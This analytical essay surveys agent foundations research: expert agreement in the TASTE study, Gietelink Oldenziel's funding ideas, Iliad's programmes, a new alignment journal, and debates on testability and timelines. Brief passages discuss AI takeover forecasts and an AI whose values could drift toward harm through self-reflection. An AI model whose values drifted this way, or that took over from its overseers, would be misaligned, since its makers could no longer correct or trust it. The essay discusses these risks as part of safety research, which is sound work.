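A newer study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), bears on the disagreement with Thomas, though it did not test either side's claim. It measured how well people and language models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals that a language model had written in response to 45 research questions. For each proposal, four of the researchers first gave scores alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

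Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the opposite pair 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. After the discussion, the figure was 49 per cent overall but 68 per cent among judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence. The opposite pair had not taken part in the conversation, so this agreement was not just the result of two people persuading each other. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that experts agree 77 per cent of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals that remained. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent, and nearly all the others were within noise of chance.

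The judges' disagreement is evidence against the idea that experts can quickly assess a colleague's direction. The proposals described experiments in the judges' own area, which should be among the easiest safety research to assess, and theoretical proposals are probably harder. The disagreement is also a problem for Gietelink Oldenziel, because these judges were insiders, and when insiders disagree this much, some of their inside knowledge must be wrong. It favors the lottery most, because if first impressions are close to chance, drawing lots among proposals that pass a basic check loses little and saves the reviewers' time.

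However, judges can agree and still be wrong, and nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which ones work. Proposals from a single model may also differ too little in quality for judges to agree on which are better. The judges had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. One reader of Anthropic's *TASTE* doubted on LessWrong that this was enough for anyone to form a considered opinion. A funder who spent a week on each proposal might judge them much better.

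### Pockets of deep expertise and false prophets

Gietelink Oldenziel turned these ideas into a funding strategy in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, his November 2023 dialogue with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott. The three assumed the field was valuable and discussed how to strengthen it.

Gietelink Oldenziel started from an essay by Schubert on "pockets of predictability". For most of history people could not predict much of nature, and they may have concluded that studying it systematically was not worthwhile. But a few things, such as the movements of the planets, were simple enough to understand with the tools of the day, and knowledge grew from there. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks expertise is patchy in a similar way, and that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up highly specific knowledge over long periods. Gietelink Oldenziel calls these groups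 "pockets of deep expertise". They are opaque to outsiders, and their progress is often partial. A pocket that has solved subproblems A, B and C but not D may have no finished answer or technology to show.

They thought most of academia was nothing like this. They estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of academic science and engineering is "predictably irrelevant", statistically manipulated or bad in some other way, and called this estimate conservative, but gave no data for it. Because groups vary so much, they concluded that alignment should "think like a VC" (venture capitalist) and make a broad range of highly specific bets. They had earlier complained of how little happened outside MIRI. They now added that alignment uses only a tiny fraction of the world's scientific talent, and that many of the young people it attracts spend their energy redoing work that already exists.

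If 5 per cent of groups are real pockets and a funder picks 20 at random, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Doubling the budget to fund 40 groups raises the chance to 87 per cent. A slight ability to recognise real pockets helps almost as much. If the funder's judgment is worth one bit, it doubles the odds that a chosen group is a real pocket, which raises the share of real pockets among the chosen groups from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. The chance of including at least one among 20 groups is then 86 per cent.

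Recognising one is difficult because of what Gietelink Oldenziel calls "False Prophets", some of them frauds and others sincerely on the wrong track. The dialogue contains no test for telling them apart, and the signs it lists do not help, since a false prophet can also be opaque, slow and unfinished. The word "predictably" gives funders a starting point. If people can predict that most work will be irrelevant, then bad work is easier to recognise than good work, and funders can discard a lot of it without understanding the rest.

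For the rest of the assessment, solved subproblems seem to be the best evidence. A group that has solved a subproblem should be able to show the solution to a competent mathematician or physicist from a neighbouring field, as Simplex could with its fractal. A group that hasn't yet solved one is much harder to assess, and the funder may have to rely on the researchers' earlier record and the quality of their objections to rival approaches.

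The comparison with venture capital fails when a funder has to decide whether to stop. A start-up finds customers or runs out of money, and its investors learn which. Work on a theory of agency can continue for decades without either happening, as long as someone pays for it, so a research funder needs a stopping rule of its own.

### Whom to recruit

The three asked themselves what they would do with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. One of Gietelink Oldenziel's colleagues proposed "Reverse MATS", which the two of them had discussed the day before. In MATS, a well-known fellowship, senior alignment researchers mentor junior ones. Reverse MATS would send a junior person who knows the alignment literature to assist an experienced academic in a field such as information theory or complexity science, and the pair would look for a connection together.

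The junior partner's job would be to catch mistakes. People in alignment know, for example, that the signal used to train a model does not necessarily become the model's goal. A busy professor could miss this and build a research programme on the opposite assumption. The other colleague doubted that the pairing should be the centre of the plan and cared more about workshops and networks through which the right academics could find the problems. Murfet, who brought singular learning theory into alignment, was a precedent, but the colleague thought he had probably been interested in alignment already. Approaching an academic cold would be harder, because the colleague knew of no introduction that would let an academic justify such a project.

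One participant, probably Gietelink Oldenziel, though the attribution is unconfirmed, listed three traits to look for in a recruit:

- **Commitment to alignment.** Otherwise the recruit may drift into making AI more capable, or use "alignment" as a label for an existing hobbyhorse.
- **Belief in theory.** The recruit should think that alignment is a deep technical problem and that experiments alone cannot guarantee safety.
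- **Acceptance that deep learning works.** The participant called this having "swallowed the bitter lesson", after an essay by Richard Sutton which argues that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted cleverness. People who had not accepted it were, surprisingly, especially common in AI departments.

The list is a sensible protection against wasted grants, but it conflicts with the strategy of making many different bets. The 64 per cent above assumes that bets succeed or fail independently. If every recruit holds the same beliefs about what alignment needs, one shared mistake could make all 20 bets fail. Commitment to alignment is also the easiest of the three traits for an applicant to fake.

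One of the three participants in the dialogue worried about people who get absorbed in the puzzles of agency and never connect them to AI risk. The LessWrong user aysja replied that the field should have more such people. Nobody yet knows what the basic concepts are, aysja argued, so working backwards from particular alignment problems could lead everyone to think along the same lines and miss surprising facts about agency. Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday all explored with open-ended curiosity before they had their theories, and aysja thought it was a mistake to demand a clear path to impact from all work when so many great scientists had none. Once the field has firmer foundations, aysja would welcome more directed work.

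The examples of three great scientists do not show how many equally curious people found nothing, and Thomas's list of laureates has the same gap. But aysja's point about correlation does not depend on those examples. A funder could address it by reserving part of its money for people who lack the first trait but have an unusual way of thinking about agents.

### Iliad and the meetings at Carnegie Mellon

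The organisation that Gietelink Oldenziel now runs has some of these features. The first ILIAD conference took place in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024, with about 120 people, according to Iliad (2025). The second, ODYSSEY, drew more than 100 people in August 2025. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions, which left the choice of topics to them. A third conference took place in Berkeley in August 2026. Gietelink Oldenziel's profile lists the announcements of all three, and of the 2025 and 2026 Agent Foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

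Iliad dates from May 2025. According to a recruitment post by its director of education, it had 15 to 20 full-time staff by August 2026, with Gietelink Oldenziel as executive director. Its ambitions include incubating new research bets "similar to Timaeus and Simplex", an institutional version of the venture investor's approach.

Iliad came closest to Reverse MATS with a six-week residency run with PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that brings researchers from other fields into alignment. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025), the goal was for participants to raise philanthropic money and continue their research, some by starting new research groups. The listing *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) offered mathematicians, physicists and others $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Unlike in Reverse MATS, established mentors guided the newcomers. The residency then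 became two programmes, according to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), a month-long taught programme called the Intensive and a three-month mentored Fellowship.

The Intensive began in London in April 2026 with 16 of 40 applicants. About 15 people took part in June and 37 in August, and by September the number of applicants per cohort had grown tenfold. The April course had 20 modules, one a day, including singular learning theory, belief states in neural networks and AI debate. Only one day was titled agent foundations, so the course teaches a range of research approaches and leaves students to choose among them. Iliad (2026) released the materials that May, with contributions from around 20 people. The director of education credited the curriculum's breadth to the network Gietelink Oldenziel had built over the years.

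Iliad selects people for the autumn programmes by "estimated mathematical strength". This criterion is fairly legible, and it is sensible if no one can judge research directions in advance, because it comes close to funding smart people. It does not test for any of the three traits.

This speed fits less well with the idea of pockets. In August 2026 Iliad added three more Fellowship cohorts, of 11 to 14 weeks each, on the grounds that little time remains before very powerful AI. Deep expertise takes far longer to build, so the fellowships can only find people who might go on to develop it. The director of education acknowledged that the hurry caused problems. Staff finished almost every module of the first Intensive two days or less before teaching it, and priorities and reporting lines were changing rapidly.

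### A journal for work that is hard to judge

The same network has tried to make theoretical work more legible, at least to other experts. After the 2024 conference, the organisers published nine workshop papers and then listed what had gone wrong. The process took more than eight months. They assigned each submitter two randomly chosen papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and it was hard to keep a consistent standard. For the second issue, they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and twice that for an exceptional one.

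This experiment grew into a full journal, the Alignment Journal, which was announced in March 2026. It is meant for foundational work that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. Each accepted paper will carry an abstract by a reviewer, explaining whom the paper is for, what it contributes and where readers should be careful. This puts Thomas's idea of expert legibility into practice, because someone with the right background spends time on the paper and writes down what they learned for readers who can't do the same.

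Gietelink Oldenziel's part in the Alignment Journal is indirect. The journal's announcement appears among their posts, and Iliad provides significant operational support, but Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are the managing editors, and eight senior editors, including Murfet, make the scholarly decisions. In September 2026 the journal was inviting submissions from selected authors and planned to open them to everyone in October. It asks for claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset. It also welcomes failed formalisations and other negative results, which would help a funder decide when to stop funding a line of research.

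The bias that Gietelink Oldenziel warned of is visible here too. When a reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, the organisers replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new journal. They may well be right, but that means the least legible work will still have to find support elsewhere.

### Ngo's grant

Some of that support comes from individuals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had cashed out some equity in OpenAI, gave Gietelink Oldenziel $20,000 towards agent foundations conferences. *My 2025 donations so far* (Ngo, 2025) lists this grant among roughly $460,000 in donations. Ngo first gave on behalf of the AI safety community as a whole and later came to think it better to bet on his personal research taste, with the conference grant falling somewhere between the two approaches.

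Later that year, Ngo was still excited about the grant but more sceptical of conferences in general, and wondered whether people got value from them or mainly went to feel high-status. Ngo wrote that this was less of a concern for agent foundations conferences, but didn't say why. Ngo has since decided that hiring research assistants directly is the most effective way to bet on that taste, and expects this to take up most of the next year's donation budget if it goes well.

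## Is agent foundations unproductive or overtaken?

Ngo once criticized the thinking behind agent foundations, arguing against "realism about rationality", the habit of treating intelligence as if it had laws like those of physics. In August 2025 an anonymous critic quoted that argument beneath Altair's *Agent foundations*. According to the quoted argument, sociologists who study happiness and investors who study start-ups get further by observation and trial than by writing elegant equations. Ngo later joined the thread to report a dramatic change of mind, and now thinks we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Ngo gave no reasons there, so the critic's case still needs an answer.

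### A theory without experiments

Altair had written that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work. The critic, a self-described outsider to AI safety, replied that experiments are how researchers find out whether their mathematics describes anything. For every simple model that predicts the world well, countless others look just as elegant and predict nothing. Stories about pure mathematics that later proved useful are poor evidence, because nobody tells the stories of the mathematics that didn't. Powerful agents may not exist yet, but humans and language models do, and anyone can easily test the language models. The critic saw little reason to trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about either when it is applied to a future AI that may be just as messy inside.

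Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which deals with energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. In Showell's view, reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems has likewise shielded the field from testing.

Gietelink Oldenziel did not take part in the thread. Altair replied that Showell had misunderstood the aim, which is a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The remark about experiments, Altair said, referred to things like running code on neural networks. Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions match reality, but has no finished theory to test yet. The work has taken a little over three years so far, and Altair would not be surprised if it needed a few more.

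Showell asked to see a prediction, and Cole Wyeth offered one based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. If a program that prints 01 for ever takes 10 bits, and one that prints these eight symbols and then only ones takes 18, the first gets 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the second, so the method gives a high probability to 0 as the next symbol. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do this kind of prediction reasonably well from the examples in a prompt, without extra training, and an experiment apparently confirmed it.

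Wyeth called the evidence very loose. "Reasonably well" is vague, and someone with no theory might also have guessed that a large language model would notice simple patterns. The fractal in the paper Gietelink Oldenziel co-authored is a much more precise prediction. But both results are about how a system predicts, so they don't answer the critic's objection about agency. The critic wanted to know, in particular, which parts of a person's or a model's thinking the idea of an agent describes well and which it describes badly.

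Commenters also argued over whether history favours theory without experiments. aysja listed ideas that came from thought alone, such as Einstein's on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an "aperiodic crystal". aysja added that most experiments come to nothing too, and that the successes of pure thought account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic answered that experiments let researchers throw out bad ideas, and that the theories on aysja's list survived because scientists checked them. The critic has the stronger argument, since Schrödinger's prediction was a claim about cells that biologists could test.

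Altair's favourite precedent, Turing, may also support the critic's argument. Altair believed that Turing worked out computability to build better computers. One reader doubted this, and another recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. If so, computability is one of the lucky survivors in the critic's argument, and we can infer little from its usefulness about whether a theory of agents will be useful too.

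Mateusz Bagiński, who found Altair's post clarifying, thought the theory might resemble either computability or the study of complex systems, where surprising observations often come before the theory that explains them. For example, biologists found that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times the energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this law from the networks that carry supplies through the body. If agency is like that, researchers who wait for a theory before measuring anything are working in the wrong order.

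A participant in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* said in 2023 that agency seemed like the sort of thing that would have a nice mathematical formalism, and that there was not much evidence against this so far. That is a reason to keep trying, but researchers who rarely make risky predictions will not find much evidence against their own field. Gietelink Oldenziel's view that outsiders cannot judge new research does not make up for this lack of evidence, because it could be used to excuse a failed programme as easily as a slow one.

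### Are human values easy to specify?

In a shortform on forecasting, Gietelink Oldenziel gave Yudkowsky a lot of credit for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people in all areas) within our lifetime when nearly all experts dismissed the idea. A commenter agreed about the timing but thought Yudkowsky had been wrong about almost everything else, including alignment.

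Much early work on alignment assumed that human values were too complicated to write down, and that an AI given an incomplete version would do something terrible. The commenter argued that language models have refuted this by showing that human values are simpler, and depend more on data, than people thought 15 or 20 years ago. On this view, engineers don't need to work out how the brain produces social instincts, because much simpler code can do the same job if it is trained on the right data. Others who argue this way stress that the models both understand what people intend and do it. The commenter thought that specifying what we want had become much easier, but not that alignment was solved. The commenter also thought that Yudkowsky's circle had shown misalignment was possible and then treated it as likely.

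Gietelink Oldenziel called this a plausible argument and said that time would tell. They conceded that Yudkowsky sometimes sounds too confident and dogmatically pessimistic. But they thought nobody had gained much evidence on alignment yet, and that plausibly nobody would until later, when it might be too late if Yudkowsky was right. They thought perhaps the most important question was how an AI's values change under reflection. They found it quite plausible that an AI could start with fairly good values and "self-reflect into evil", depending on how wide the "basin of attraction" around helpfulness and harmlessness is. They had only weak expectations either way, and added that "plausibly friendliness is magic".

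A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place. Suppose an AI's values begin 1 per cent away from what its makers intended, on some scale, and each round of reflection multiplies the gap by 0.9. After 50 rounds the gap is about 0.005 per cent. If each round multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the gap passes 100 per cent before the fiftieth round. A test before any reflection finds a gap of 1 per cent in both cases, so it can't show whether the gap will shrink or grow. Good behaviour by today's models is real evidence that people can specify values, as the commenter said, but it is much weaker evidence that those values will last.

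TsviBT (2024) gives a reason in *TsviBT's Shortform* to expect a lot of this kind of change. A highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and acquiring that knowledge changes the mind deeply, so strong goal-directed forces act on everything in it. On this account, reflective stability matters for any mind that keeps learning, whether or not it resembles an ideal agent.

The commenter expected the data an AI has received to be the best predictor of how its values change, followed by its learning algorithm. Another participant thought a superintelligence with good values was unlikely to abandon them after reflecting on them, unless its makers had imposed the good behaviour from outside, for instance by finding an internal signal that tracks goodness and keeping it high. A third thought people had drawn overconfident conclusions from how language models worked in 2022 and 2023.

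Researchers could test these views by taking several models with good values, disturbing those values slightly, and letting each model revise its own principles and help train its successor over many rounds. If the disturbances shrank, and the training data predicted where each model ended up, that would support the commenter's view. If small disturbances grew, or models trained on the same data ended up with very different values, that would support Gietelink Oldenziel's worry, and a theory of which minds keep their goals would become much more valuable.

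The most informative version has to wait for AIs that keep learning during deployment. Gietelink Oldenziel's August 2026 post "Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have" opens with an AI's ability to update its own weights during deployment. People do something like this all the time, but today's models largely stay fixed between training runs, which may partly explain why their values look so steady.

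### From a bet on 2030 to superintelligence by Christmas

Yudkowsky's own reason for giving up on agent foundations was that the mathematics, even if correct, might be finished only after the first very powerful AI was built.

Recent events have strengthened this objection. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that progress there had sped up. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) concludes that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. By contrast, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam,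 2026) makes the sceptical case about AI that improves itself.

Until about 2018 or 2019, Gietelink Oldenziel did not seriously consider that AGI might arrive within their lifetime. They later called this a mistake, and thought a reasonable observer would have given AGI more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 50 years.

Some years later, probably in 2022, Gietelink Oldenziel made a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Gietelink Oldenziel paid Kokotajlo $1,000 up front, and Kokotajlo agreed to pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. Ramana Kumar would decide the outcome. Under the guidelines, an AGI should at least equal any human in virtually every relevant domain, turn vague instructions into tasks and carry them out, and solve hard open problems in mathematics unlike any in its training data. It also had to withstand adversarial questioning and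 reason well about causes and counterfactuals. Kumar could change these criteria as people learned more about intelligence.

The odds suggest scepticism about AGI by 2030. Someone who cares only about expected dollars breaks even when the chance of no AGI is 1,000/1,100, or 91 per cent, so they would take the bet only if they put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 9 per cent. But someone who thinks AGI would make savings worthless loses little by losing this bet, and might see it as a loan that earns about 1.2 per cent a year above inflation. Gietelink Oldenziel's explanation is more informative than the odds. They expected machine learning to beat people soon at virtually all clearly defined tasks with plenty of data, almost purely through scale, but doubted that scale would be enough for vague tasks with little data.

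In the shortform on forecasting, Gietelink Oldenziel described a rapid AI takeoff already under way, "plausibly culminating in superintelligence by the end of this decade". They now said that training on internet text with huge computing power was almost all that AGI needed, though they still rejected the pure scaling hypothesis, which holds that nothing else is needed. They did not blame themselves for missing this. Shane Legg and Hans Moravec had forecast it decades ahead, but for each of them dozens of other forecasters were wrong, and even in 2018 the evidence for scaling justified only a moderate change of mind.

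"Superintelligence this Christmas", posted on 18 September 2026, is more cautious than its title. It says that a strong form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is plausibly imminent or already under way, and that "we may be on track" for superintelligence by Christmas if companies keep racing. Gietelink Oldenziel noted that this was faster than any forecast, including ones that people had considered outrageously fast. If it is right, they will lose their $1,000.

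This is hard to reconcile with slow research. One of Iliad's 14-week fellowships would end on Christmas Day if it started on the day of the post. The new fellowships make sense if Christmas is only one of several possibilities, or if a few months of theory can still be useful. Gietelink Oldenziel has not said publicly which of these they believe, so the most developed defence of long projects comes from other people.

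### Handing over unfinished work

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people can hand it to future AIs that can do research. Someone will have to tell these AIs what to work on. Humans who have partly developed a theory of agency can ask the AIs to turn it into practical methods, rather than rely more completely on the AIs' own judgment about which ideas matter. The argument doesn't assume that powerful AI is probably far off.

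A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than none, but thought short timelines cut the value of such work by about a factor of ten. The work also takes time away from testing current models or working on policy.

Theory can still be the better choice even if short timelines cut its value by a factor of ten. Suppose an hour of theory is worth 3 units if decades remain and 0.3 if only a year or two does, while an hour of empirical work is worth 1 unit either way. Theory is then the better choice whenever the chance of having decades is above 0.7/2.7, or about 26 per cent. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both the probability of each scenario and how much a strategy would achieve in it. Anyone who shares Patel's forecast will probably put the chance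 of having decades well below 26 per cent, and on these numbers should choose empirical work.

In a 2023 defence, Davidmanheim gives two reasons to adjust the sum. Good mathematicians are not always good machine-learning engineers, so moving them to empirical work may gain less than a full unit. Regulation or a deliberate slowdown could also add time, perhaps a decade or two, between the first AGI and much stronger systems. Christiano's proposed pause would have a similar effect if governments and companies adopted it.

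### Which work could AI take over?

How well such a handover would go depends on which parts of the work AI can do. Patel's forecast is based partly on AI's progress in verifiable domains, where someone can reliably check an answer.

At first sight this favours prosaic alignment. If researchers can measure a failure, such as how often a model flatters its users, an AI agent could try a method, see whether the number improves and try again. Work on the foundations of agency has no such number, so an AI that proposes a new definition of "goal" can't use a score to check whether the definition is right. In the study by Baig and colleagues, the best language model did only modestly better than chance at judging research proposals.

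Theorems are different, because a computer can check a formal proof even when nobody trusts the system that wrote it. AI has recently solved famous open problems in mathematics (the "avalanche" of Patel's title), so a shortage of people who can prove theorems may soon stop limiting the field. Someone would still have to choose the definitions and decide which theorems are worth proving. If a researcher defines "goal" badly and asks for a proof that some class of agents keeps its goals, the AI may return a valid proof of a useless theorem.

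Nesov's argument therefore works best for theory that has reached a precise question. An AI could start work tomorrow on a conjecture about when quantilizers remain stable over a lifetime of decisions. If it has only a note saying that agency is confusing, it must make the choices that human theorists were supposed to make. With little time left, theorists would do better to turn their confusions into exact problems, and to say what would count as a wrong answer, than to finish proofs themselves.

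### Theory that speeds up AI

Faster progress in theory may also bring dangerous AI closer, a risk that Gietelink Oldenziel accepted in the comment on secrecy. They thought government spies were an unlikely threat to a research group. But they added that if a group such as MIRI built a safe prototype on unusual principles, a rival using AI might find it worthwhile to search through the group's work.

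Davidmanheim considered mathematical research among the safety work least relevant to capabilities. But a reader of that defence had kept several ideas private for more than a year because thinking about agent foundations so often led close to something useful for building AI. The reader gave search and planning as obvious examples, and wrote that it is hard to know in advance whether studying the limits of a planning method will help someone build a better planner.

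Wyeth's comment in the Altair thread contains a possible case. Wyeth cited Peter Bloem's finding that a network gets better at predicting text if it is first trained on a Solomonoff-like task, as further evidence that Solomonoff induction is a good model of what language models do. If that holds at scale, a successful prediction from theory also shows how to train a stronger model. Capabilities researchers can use the kind of testable results about real systems that critics ask the field for, and an unfinished agenda published for future AI researchers is also available to those working on capabilities.
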